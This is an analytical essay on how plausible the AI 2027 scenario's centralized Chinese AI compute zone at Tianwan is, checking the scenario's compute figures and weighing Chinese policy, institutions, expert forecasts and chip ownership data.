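# How plausible is a centralized national AI compute zone in China?

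## The compute zone in the AI 2027 scenario

The Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) is a fictional computing site on the coast of eastern China. It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the story, the Chinese government is short of advanced chips and afraid of losing a race with the United States. It sends most of the country's new AI chips to one guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, puts one company in charge, and over time moves the best researchers there. In reality, too, compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) is scarce in China, largely because the United States restricts exports of the best chips, so someone has to decide how to allocate it.

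Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and wrote an earlier AI scenario in 2021. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, who was finishing his degrees at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material in a livelier style. They built the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one ending the leading American company, OpenBrain, races ahead, and in the other it slows down. They invented OpenBrain and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies. In a footnote to the web edition, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the Chinese firms with strong projects in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI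 that can match people at most intellectual work.

According to a November 2025 note in the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. They also regard their forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because for those years they could extend trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The founding of the zone falls within that period, but none of those trends concerns what the Chinese leadership will decide.

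### The zone, month by month

In the AI 2027 scenario, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. AI 2027 measures compute in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the performance of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. China has 3 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.5 million a year before. Of the added 1.5 million, 450,000 come from about 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300 systems, 800,000 from 2 million Ascend 910C chips made by Huawei, and 250,000 from about a million weaker chips that Chinese firms may import legally.

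The General Secretary, the head of the Communist Party, has until now preferred factories to software. Hawks in the Party change his mind, and he starts what AI 2027 calls the nationalization of Chinese AI research. In the story, the state commands the companies but does not buy them. At first the firms only have to share information. Over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent and pool their insights, datasets and compute. The zone at Tianwan is to contain a new datacentre for DeepCent, along with secure offices and housing to which the researchers will eventually move.

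In AI 2027, almost 50% of China's AI compute is working for the DeepCent-led group by mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone. The chips in the first figure stay in the companies' own datacentres, where they are mostly finishing work that was already running. By the end of the year, the companies share model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and divide the work, so that one campus trains a new model while another generates training data and another runs experiments. The percentages are no higher because much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems for social networks and other online services, or sits in small clusters too far apart to be useful, and because some new chips were already on order for companies that do not want to give everything to the national effort. The zone's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of 2026.

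The zone is still nearly empty at this point. It has the electrical capacity for what would be the world's largest single-site cluster, but the chips to fill it are at least a year away. One or two American companies have bigger clusters spread over several sites.

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, and the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. The zone now holds 40% of China's AI compute, or 2 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts, and its operators have cut its outside network connections ("airgapping") and isolated its parts from one another. DeepCent still struggles to make lower-quality chips of different makes work together. AI 2027 assumes that the stolen model fixes most of this problem within about a month.

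By August 2027 the zone has grown to 5 million H100-equivalents and 4 gigawatts, with 60% of China's compute. Nearly all new chips go there. DeepCent uses another 15% of the country's compute outside the zone for less sensitive work. China as a whole has 10% of the world's compute, against 20% for OpenBrain alone, and AI 2027 describes centralization as China's only advantage. The Pentagon is drawing up plans for physical attacks on Chinese datacentres.

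The slowdown ending takes the zone a little further. In December 2027 DeepCent works entirely from there. Concentration has given it strong security sooner than it could otherwise have had it, and also a single point of failure. American cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, cost the Chinese project about 25% of its speed in December and 40% by February 2028. With the network closed, the most promising ways in are the supply chain for incoming chips, the few people on site and the power supply. (The "special economic zones" that both countries open in 2028 are something else: they are districts for robot factories.)

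### Checking the figures

Most of these numbers are consistent with each other. If 2 million is 40% of China's compute, then China has 5 million; if 5 million is 60%, it has about 8.3 million. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Interpolating between those dates gives about 45 million in February 2027 and 70 million in August.

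| Date in the story | China's AI compute (H100-equivalents) | Compute in the zone | Power draw of the zone | Zone's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | Little or none yet | Capacity ready, chips to come | Close to zero |
| February 2027 | 5 million (implied) | 2 million (40%) | 2 GW | 4 to 5% (implied) |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million (implied) | 5 million (60%) | 4 GW | 6 to 7% (implied) |

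The implied figure of 5 million for February 2027 is sound. Dean projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25 times a year and that China's share will stay roughly constant. At that rate, China's 3 million in mid-2026 would reach 5 million in seven or eight months.

The zone's own total of 2 million H100-equivalents is harder to reach. China gains 2 million H100-equivalents between mid-2026 and February 2027, and sending 80 to 90% of them to the zone would supply only 1.6 to 1.8 million. AI 2027 instead takes 80% of the 2.5 million added since early 2026, when China had half as much compute, and gets exactly 2 million. But the same footnote dates the 80% rule from mid-2026, so the calculation includes chips that arrived before the zone existed. Moving some older chips to Tianwan would make up the difference. The DeepCent group already commands about 1.5 million H100-equivalents elsewhere,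 and about a quarter of those would be enough. Without such a move, the zone would hold 32 to 36% of the national total, which would hardly change the scenario.

The figures for the next period fit better. From February to August 2027, China adds about 3.3 million and the zone adds 3 million, or 90%, which is consistent with a share that rises from 80% towards 100%. But AI 2027 is inconsistent about where that rise begins. Its mid-2026 chapter puts the zone's share of new chips above 90% by the end of the year, while a footnote to its August 2027 chapter puts the late-2026 share at 80%. The August 2027 chapter also describes almost all of China's compute as working for DeepCent, but the figures in the footnote add up to 75%.

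The short summary on the scenario's website contains a larger mismatch. Under the heading 2026, AI Futures Project sends *all* new chips to the zone and gives it 10% of the world's AI compute. On Dean's projection, 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 is 4 million H100-equivalents, and China would have fewer than 5 million in total. The zone would therefore need more than 80% of the country's AI compute half a year after its founding. In the full text, 10% is China's or DeepCent's share of the world's compute in August 2027, and the summary probably applies the national figure to the zone. The zone's share gets closer to 10% in later chapters but stays below it. If every new chip after August went to Tianwan and China kept 10 to 12% of the world total, the zone would end 2027 with 7 to 9%. The full text is the better guide, and for most of the story its zone is about half the size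 of the one in the summary.

Dean's world total of 18 million H100-equivalents was a good guess. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The zone of February 2027 would therefore be a little larger than everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but on a single site. Its power draw is also believable. A kilowatt for each H100-equivalent is more than the 700 watts that Dean expected as a world average for 2026, as one would expect from older and less efficient chips.

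The scenario's estimate of Chinese chip supply is much shakier. Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while the scenario needs 2 million of the 910C model alone in the year to mid-2026. The periods don't match exactly, but that can't explain a fivefold difference. With 400,000 Huawei chips instead of 2 million, and all else equal, China's total of 3 million H100-equivalents would fall by about a fifth. Nobody outside China knows the true total with any precision. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at such a wide range that it calls for Washington to make cloud providers identify their customers. Ownership data only set an upper limit on China's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies hold over 70%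 of the world's AI compute, so a Chinese share of 12% is possible but not confirmed.

### Seven claims in one story

The zone joins at least seven claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the next.

- Beijing decides where most new AI chips go. This needs no zone. Officials could give DeepCent first call on every shipment and leave the chips in a dozen existing datacentres.
- The chips stand on one site. A cloud company could build a campus of that size for its own reasons, with no order from above and no rivals inside the fence. The scenario also has a counterexample, since OpenBrain's 2.5 million H100-equivalents sit on campuses across the United States with fibre between them.
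- The laboratories merge under one leader. In the story this begins while the zone is still waiting for its chips, so even the authors do not make it depend on the site.
- The researchers move there. Engineers can run a datacentre from another city, and a state that wants secrecy could guard them where they already live.
- The site is next to a nuclear plant. If Tianwan turned out to be unsuitable, a planner could choose coal, hydropower or wind somewhere else and change nothing else in the plan.
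- The site has no connection to outside networks. Several separate sites could each be sealed, and one enormous site could stay online to serve customers.
- It all happens fast: the order comes in mid-2026, the site holds 2 million H100-equivalents some eight months later, and the merger takes about a year. A reader might think the other six claims likely by 2032 and very unlikely by 2027.

Some of the scenario's claims depend on each other. Relocation makes little sense without a site to move to. One perimeter is easier to guard than twenty, so a government that cares most about spies and sabotage has a reason to prefer a single site. But isolating that site makes it harder to share work with others. In the scenario, companies are dividing tasks between campuses in late 2026, and a site that closes its outside connections a few months later can no longer take much part. *AI 2027* does not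 discuss this conflict, though by August 2027 it has DeepCent's chips outside the zone doing only lower-stakes work. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) treats the protection of model weights and of research secrets as separate problems. Closing the network helps most with the weights, which are enormous files, but a researcher can still memorize a secret and leave with it. The guarded housing is presumably meant to reduce that risk.

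The story also leaves out that a good part of the compute Chinese companies use may be outside China, which complicates the first claim. Dean estimated the Chinese share of world compute use at about 14% at the end of 2024. That estimate combines the chips of the four big Chinese internet companies with around half of those in the "rest of the world" category, because so many chips in that category were in Malaysia and Singapore. The added chips make up nearly a third of the Chinese total. Some of them may have been smuggled into China, but a company that rents the others in Johor cannot hand them over to Tianwan, even if Beijing orders it to.

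Most of DeepCent's relative gain comes from reassigning chips rather than from growth in China's share of world compute. In Dean's forecast, that share stays nearly flat, but the part used for AGI development rises from 2 or 3% of the world total at the end of 2024 to 12% at the end of 2027. The reassigned chips would otherwise have been used for video recommendations or cloud customers, and their owners earn money from them.

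### Who decides about computing in China

The story has almost nobody between the General Secretary and DeepCent. In China as it is, a good many organizations stand there.

The Party leadership, made up of General Secretary Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee, sets priorities and can override everyone else. Its stated priority is broader than a race to AGI. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes an industry that has moved from pilot projects to deployment across the economy to support productivity, digital governance and national security. Leaders who want AI in every factory and hospital have a use for chips in many places.

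The State Council, China's cabinet, is headed by the premier and turns priorities into policy through its ministries and commissions. The most relevant of these for large construction is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, which has a say over major investment and energy projects. In 2022 it led the launch of East Data, West Computing, a programme to move computing work from the crowded east to hubs with cheaper power, mostly in the west. The National Data Administration, a newer body under the NDRC, works on the plan to connect the country's computing centres and schedule their capacity jointly.

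Provinces and cities control much of what a datacentre needs locally, such as land, permits and subsidies. They also run their own AI projects. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes one in which the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone works with Huawei and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Although its name resembles that of the zone in AI 2027, East Lake is one of China's many development zones, which are an ordinary tool of local economic policy.

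The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own the long-distance networks and also large datacentres. Since the state owns them, it can direct them more easily than it can direct the private cloud companies, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Dean calls these four companies the "Big Four" and estimates that they held about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips and also sells cloud services. Some AI laboratories, like the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, are departments of the cloud companies, and others, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are separate firms. A real DeepCent would have to come from one or more of these laboratories, and others would own most of the compute it needed.

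### After mid-2026

The summer in which the scenario's General Secretary acts has passed. One of the scenario's premises, that China is short of chips, still fits the facts. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, discusses Chinese developers' limited access to leading chips for training, running and safety-testing their models.

China's AI laboratories look less like the scenario. According to the trade outlet Forkast, DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, with a filing planned for late 2026 and a debut in the second quarter of 2027. Moonshot AI has separately raised $3.5 billion. State-backed investors have put money into DeepSeek, so the state may be gaining influence there through ownership, but this is much less drastic than folding the firm into a collective under a rival. Firms about to lose their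 researchers and chips to a national project would also be unlikely to seek a stock-market listing, though a listing does not rule out undisclosed cooperation.

If centralization began quietly, it would be hard to detect from outside. It starts this way in the scenario, where the companies at first only exchange ideas while they finish their own work. A building site with a two-gigawatt power supply is much harder to conceal, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note, in a passage on arms control, that major datacentres are hard to miss.

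## The case that Beijing would build one national site

Kokotajlo and colleagues make their case for the zone in a few sentences of story. In that passage, reposted by Manuel on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, the General Secretary "commits fully to the big AI push he had previously tried to avoid". In its summary on the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project writes that China is falling behind "in large part due to their lack of compute". Neither text includes a reason for a government with too few chips to put them all in one place. A reader has to reconstruct the argument from the rest of the story and from other writing about Chinese AI. It has four premises: the leaders come to see advanced AI as decisive, splitting scarce chips among rivals wastes them, one site is easier to guard than many, and the Party can make companies obey.

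### The four premises

Beijing would have a strong reason to take chips away from companies that earn money with them if it expected AI to take over AI research, rather than be just one useful technology among many. The first country to reach that point might pull away from the rest. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's models speed up its algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and triple its pace by January 2027. At that speed, a six-month lag soon becomes impossible to make up. Chinese leaders who believed this would accept large losses elsewhere to stay in the race.

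Chips are scarce, and rival laboratories use up compute by each training their own models and repeating experiments that others have already run. If six laboratories with equal shares of compute merged, they could train one model on six times as much compute, or train one of the old size and spend the rest on experiments. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, Kokotajlo gave a rule of thumb that ten times the compute might make AI research about three times faster. He was discussing what would happen after a treaty collapsed, but by the same rule the merged laboratory would be about 2.4 times as fast as each was alone.

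That probably overstates the gain. The leading Chinese laboratories publish many of their models for anyone to download, so each can already learn from the others. They have also done better than the premise suggests. In July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with more than two trillion parameters. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Kimi and Xi* that month, Aqib Zakaria said that the gap to American models was not growing much even though China had far less compute. He wondered whether rented chips in Malaysia explained it.

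The lower quality of Chinese chips is another reason to concentrate them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubts that Huawei's chips will ever match Nvidia's one for one. He said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that Chinese firms are trying to compensate by networking more chips into larger clusters. However, a large cluster needn't be the only one in the country.

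In AI 2027, China's leaders know better than most how badly companies guard their secrets, because their spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. The story grades OpenBrain's security on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. OpenBrain starts at level 2, where a company can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers. Level 3 protects against insiders and the best criminal groups, but protection against states requires level 4 or 5. OpenBrain reaches level 3 by mid-2026, and Chinese intelligence still thinks it can steal the weights, perhaps once. Leaders who plan such a theft will expect the Americans to try the same. To reach level 4, a single site would need one set of guards, vetted staff and inspected hardware instead of the dozen sets needed for a dozen company campuses.

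The security argument for a single site assumes that China has something to steal. As long as Chinese laboratories release the weights of their best models, a guarded site protects only their training methods and unreleased work. The argument would become stronger if they kept more models closed, which may happen. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of forecasts from July 2026, cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. It also notes that some Chinese developers have begun to keep models closed to make money.

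The Party has a record of making companies obey. A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recounts how officials halted Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. State bodies also took board seats at some technology companies, and the government ruined much of the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. Officials with this much power could presumably also tell cloud companies where to put new chips.

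Beijing wouldn't have to give orders to many companies. Podcast host Jordan Schneider says that Moonshot gets all its compute from Alibaba, so an order to Alibaba would reach Moonshot too. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) relays a report in the Chinese outlet Leiphone that big technology firms increasingly buy export-controlled Nvidia B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries, which concentrates demand among fewer buyers.

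But in Carnegie's examples the state mostly stops or punishes something. Ordering competitors to build something together is harder, and Irene Zhang, a staff writer at ChinaTalk, could not think of a case in which big Chinese technology companies had cooperated. Her colleague Lily Ottinger thinks the government prefers that they don't. The state's influence over DeepSeek also seems limited. The company recently raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Some of the rest came from the government, but Liang kept full voting control, according to ETO. Zhang takes this as a reason to doubt that DeepSeek has accepted the role of national champion.

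Money is also a limit. R. David Edelman of MIT, who appeared on the Brookings podcast with Chan, thinks the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon is probably larger than anything the Party can marshal for AI now, though he invites others to check his figures. Advocates of a national project could use this to argue that a government that can't outspend its rivals has more reason to stop its own companies from duplicating each other's work.

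Together, the premises support pooling much more strongly than they support building a single site. Only security, and perhaps the need for very large clusters, favours a single site.

*AI 2027* also contains an objection to its own story. When someone in Washington suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, the president's advisers reply that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". No adviser raises a similar objection in the passage where Beijing makes its decision.

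### What Kokotajlo has said since

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. Kokotajlo stressed this difference to Lawfare, describing *AI 2027* as the team's "best guess at each moment" of the most likely next step, so he means the zone in that scenario as a prediction. But the zone comes after several other guesses, and a long series of guesses is much less likely to be right than any one of them.

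His remarks on China in these interviews are more about its position in the race than about how it organizes AI development. He told Lawfare that American companies lead Chinese ones by about six months, the same lag that *AI 2027* gave for mid-2026. He also warned that if all the frontier companies are based in one country, its government could create a monopoly by nationalizing them. He was arguing for spreading AI across countries, and mainly had the United States in mind.

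*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarizes a longer interview with Kokotajlo from late July. His median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028. He thinks that about 99% of the world's AI compute sits in large datacentres that governments could declare to each other, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. Plan A would put some new Chinese datacentres in Canada, where the US could destroy them if the deal broke down. The summary does not discuss whether China would build a single national site.

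Kokotajlo believes that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. If he is right, pooling is less urgent than the story suggests, because several separate laboratories can follow a leader with fairly few resources. Pooling would become urgent once they could no longer follow American work. In *AI 2027* this happens in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides to keep Agent-2 to itself, half a year after the fictional zone is set up.

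### Whether Beijing thinks AGI is decisive

The case depends most on the first premise, since leaders who don't expect AGI to be decisive won't fund the rest. In the spring of 2025, outsiders could not tell what Beijing expected. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* looks for indirect evidence in how *AI 2027* was treated in China. It covers nine items, most of them published between 4 and 7 April 2025. An article on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, reproduced the scenario's timeline but removed every mention of China, including the zone. Yet the scenario's own website, which describes coup plots against the Party, remained accessible in China without special software.

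The analysis attributes the cuts mostly to self-censorship and suggests that the censors left the website alone because few people were reading about it, though one discussion thread drew 155,000 views. It calls the evidence that China had "woken up" ambiguous and lists signs that would point to a change: steady blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, more uniform discussion at home and an official line on China's AI ambitions. An editor's deletions at Sina Finance are weak evidence of what the Politburo believes.

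Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI has long been a top priority for the Party. He thinks foreign commentators have missed this because they look only at applications. He notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan already listed general AI models among its research aims. In 2020, the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025. That month, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan followed in August, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

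Some of these documents are weaker evidence than Johnson takes them to be. He concedes that Xi's first big speech on AI, in 2018, did not use the term AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models" with industry-specific ones, and Johnson reads this as AGI entering industrial policy. But general-purpose models like those companies already sell are far from the systems in *AI 2027* that replace human researchers. The documents do show that senior Party figures want China at the frontier, but not that they expect a race that one country can decisively win.

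On the Brookings podcast in June 2026, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are convinced of the importance of AI but not of AGI. They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, much as they once wanted the internet there. He said some Chinese founders talk about AGI, but for the most part it is not their overriding goal. Edelman agreed that Beijing is focused on applications while American laboratories pursue AGI. But he also thought the idea of a race is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy, so even on this account Beijing is not indifferent to the race.

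Johnson and Chan disagree more about AGI than about the zone. Johnson argues that Beijing has two inseparable aims, breakthroughs at the frontier and the spread of AI through the economy, and that it needs the second for its legitimacy. He describes a "new national system", an updated form of the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), which concentrates state, company and research resources on one strategic goal. Under this system, he says, the state builds computing centres and sets standards, companies turn breakthroughs into products, and provinces run their own programmes. The capital's 2023 measures called for pooling compute, but across several clouds. A zone that takes 80 to 90% of all new chips would leave few for spreading AI through the economy, which both men think Beijing cares about. Johnson's evidence would support a zone at Tianwan only if the leaders also decided that the frontier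 matters so much that everything else can wait.

The Carnegie paper raises another problem for this account. It argues that Chinese leaders loosen control over AI and use technology for growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong.

- From 2017 to early 2020 they thought China was catching up, and AI companies got a national plan, a great deal of money and few rules.
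- From 2020 to late 2022 they thought it largely had caught up, and the crackdown followed.
- ChatGPT then showed them that they were behind. In 2023 regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI after scholars and companies objected.
- DeepSeek's R1 model restored their confidence in early 2025, but the economy stayed weak. The two factors had until then moved together, so Carnegie Endowment researchers do not predict which way policy will go.

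In *AI 2027*, fear of falling behind leads the state to take over, whereas in Carnegie's history the same fear has led it to loosen its controls. That history covers only three completed periods, and the controls in them concerned content, data and market power, never who gets the chips. A sense of being behind also prompted a mobilization in 2017, which relied on provinces and cities competing to become AI hubs and on government funds that invested in inland regions where private investors were scarce.

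Beijing's chip policy is perhaps the best available evidence of how soon it expects AGI. Schneider points out on the ChinaTalk podcast that China seems reluctant to buy American chips even when Washington offers them, because it wants to build up its own chipmakers, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have to bear the consequences. That policy makes sense if the government thinks AGI is many years away, but leaders who expected it in 2027 would presumably take every chip they could get. For now, the companies seem more eager for compute than the state is.

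Schneider and Zakaria believe that Chinese officials see AI as a normal technology, to be spread widely with good cybersecurity. But Schneider says this view may be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and he doesn't doubt that the government could change course if a model frightened it. The White House changed course in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved very good at finding ways to break into computers.

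### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

Schneider, Zakaria, Ottinger and Zhang explored that possibility. They started from a claim by Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026. They imagined such a model, called it GLM 6, and asked what Beijing would do with it.

In the first scenario, "let it rip", Z.ai puts the weights online within hours of the announcement. Security experts soon find that the model can discover unknown software flaws. Beijing sees the danger, but it also sees foreign companies switching to Chinese AI, so it lets the release stand. It then introduces a stricter licensing system that tests later models for hacking ability.

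The second takes its name from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos so they could repair their systems. Chinese ministries and state companies such as State Grid get GLM 6 first. They patch their own software, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. The evaluation drags on because no official wants to be held responsible for what happens after a release. Trusted companies get access after two months, and other Chinese firms some months later. The public eventually gets a weakened version.

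In the third scenario, the state restricts access to the model. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, demands exclusive access to new models, and the security services recognize GLM 6 as a weapon. Z.ai installs the full version inside government bodies, including the military, and sells a weakened one to everybody else. In return it gets a lucrative contract, and officials pressure its competitors to sign over much of their compute. Vetted researchers then build cyberweapons for the state at what appears to be a normal company.

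| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State lock-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Schneider puts the chance of the lock-down at 15% because he thinks Xi learned from the technology crackdown that the state can't be relied on to produce the breakthroughs that keep a country near the frontier. He expects tighter rules, small state shareholdings and a staged release over the next two years. He doesn't expect the best models to stay open, since a security state gains little from giving everyone hacking tools.

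Zakaria is the most sceptical, at 10%. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny, and Xi had praised openness at the World AI Conference. Zakaria said on the podcast that the government would have to learn that a model was exceptional, believe the laboratory, and then reverse everything it had been saying in public. He doubts that regulators test for hacking or biological risks at all.

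Ottinger, whose estimate is 20%, argues that private companies have already built excellent models on their own, so the Party may doubt that state involvement would produce anything better. She also thinks that powerful people in Beijing want Chinese developers to have the best tools. She worries that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the industry.

Zhang wrote the lock-down scenario and is the only one to rank it first, at 45%, "even though we won't find out". She gives open release 30% and staged access 25%. She considers the government deeply conservative and notes that it has begun to speak of preventing AI risks before they spread. It also has a history of secret strategic projects, from the nuclear weapons programme to the hidden factories of the Third Front. In reply to Zakaria's objection, she says regulators are probably in close touch with the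 laboratories and know what is coming, whatever the formal rules are. She thinks taking one model out of circulation would do China little harm because another of its many laboratories would soon catch up. She sees staffing as the main obstacle, since China has few star researchers and many of them have lived abroad, which makes the security services wary. Her scenario therefore has the state absorb part of an existing laboratory instead of founding a secret one.

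The estimates for the lock-down average 22.5%, but Zhang's is well above those of three colleagues, who average 15%. (On the podcast Schneider says that all three gave 15%, which doesn't match the figures in ChinaTalk's article.) He also asked several language models. Kimi's estimates for the lock-down went as high as 45% and DeepSeek's as high as 30%, but these are not evidence about Beijing.

These figures are for a secret model and a favoured company, not for the zone, and they assume that a Chinese equivalent of Mythos has already arrived. They don't set an upper limit for the zone either, because Beijing could build one huge site without hiding any model. Zhang's argument for secrecy also weakens the case for Tianwan, because she thinks the state could run such a system unnoticed among the many ordinary datacentres that companies are filling with chips. Her scenario comes closest to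 *AI 2027* when Z.ai's competitors hand over their compute, but some of that compute is in Southeast Asia and stays there.

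## The case that companies and provinces keep computing divided

In Irene Zhang's lock-down scenario, officials press Z.ai's competitors to sign over much of their compute. Most of those chips already have paying users. Many companies and local governments own China's AI chips, and nearly all these owners benefit from keeping them. Provincial officials also have good career reasons to keep building their own centres. On this view, Beijing would have to work against these incentives to fill a single site. The analysts who describe these incentives were writing about Chinese industrial policy, not AI 2027, so applying their work to the zone is an inference.

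### Who owns the chips

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of June 2026, according to an industry ministry briefing that IT Home covered in *China's AI Compute Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, and the ministry counts at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. An Nvidia H100 performs about a thousandth of an EFLOPS at that precision, so the official total equals roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents on paper. The AI 2027 scenario has 3 million in mid-2026. The official total rose by 177% in a year, according to United Daily News in *Only Seven Provinces Exceed 75% Rack Occupancy* (2026), which is faster than the doubling in the scenario.

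Such conversions can go badly wrong. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, equates the 190 EFLOPS expected this year in Guizhou, a poor south-western province, with only 47,000 H100s. It uses the H100's peak speed on low-precision work, which is about four times its 16-bit speed. At that rate the whole country would have about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The ministry specifies 16-bit precision, so 2.2 million is the fairer estimate, but it includes many chips that hardly anyone uses.

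Guo Jin (2026), of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *Making 500 AI Computing Centres “Useful and Profitable”* that the chips are spread over more than 500 AI computing centres. The average centre therefore has about 4,400 H100-equivalents, and about 450 such centres would match the fictional zone of February 2027. Guo divides the operators into four groups and gives shares for all but the local state companies, whose share works out to about a quarter.

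| Operators | Market share | How they are doing |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom | 28% | Profitable overall |
| Public cloud companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent | 25% | Close to turning a profit |
| Specialist computing firms | 22% | Leaders do well, many older and smaller firms lose money |
| Local state companies | About 25% (implied) | Much idle capacity |

These figures seem to contradict Dean's estimate that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had nearly two-thirds of the AI compute he attributed to China at the end of 2024. Part of the explanation may be that Dean counted chips, while Guo Jin describes the market for running computing centres. An internet company can put its own servers in a centre that a telecom operator runs. If so, an order to the four companies would reach much more compute than Guo Jin's 25% suggests, but some of it would be in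 centres that others run.

Smaller laboratories mostly depend on somebody else's chips, as Moonshot does on Alibaba's. David Lin writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) that DeepSeek has lately preferred state-backed investors who can provide access to compute over investors who can only offer money. Lin, a former CIA analyst who now advises an American technology policy group, attributes this more to the scarcity of compute than to any wish to please the government.

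Companies also keep their computing separate when they build in the same place. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 89 datacentre projects by the end of June 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *Xi Jinping Visits Ulanqab, a Centre of China's AI Computing* lists Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the owners.

The NDRC, China's planning agency, cites estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) in new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to a South China Morning Post report that The Korea Times carried as *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder*. This national total combines spending by many investors and covers more than AI chips.

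According to Guo Jin, only about a quarter of China's AI compute is for training. Most of the rest presumably runs finished models for users, a task called inference. A quarter of 2.2 million H100-equivalents is about 550,000, whereas the DeepCent group in AI 2027 already has about 1.5 million in mid-2026. The comparison is rough because some of DeepCent's work, such as generating training data, is also inference. Even so, a national project of DeepCent's size would have to take chips from services that people use. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, 142% more than a year before, according to a National Data Administration report covered in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

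State-owned companies would lose too. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130% in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's AI computing business grew 95%.

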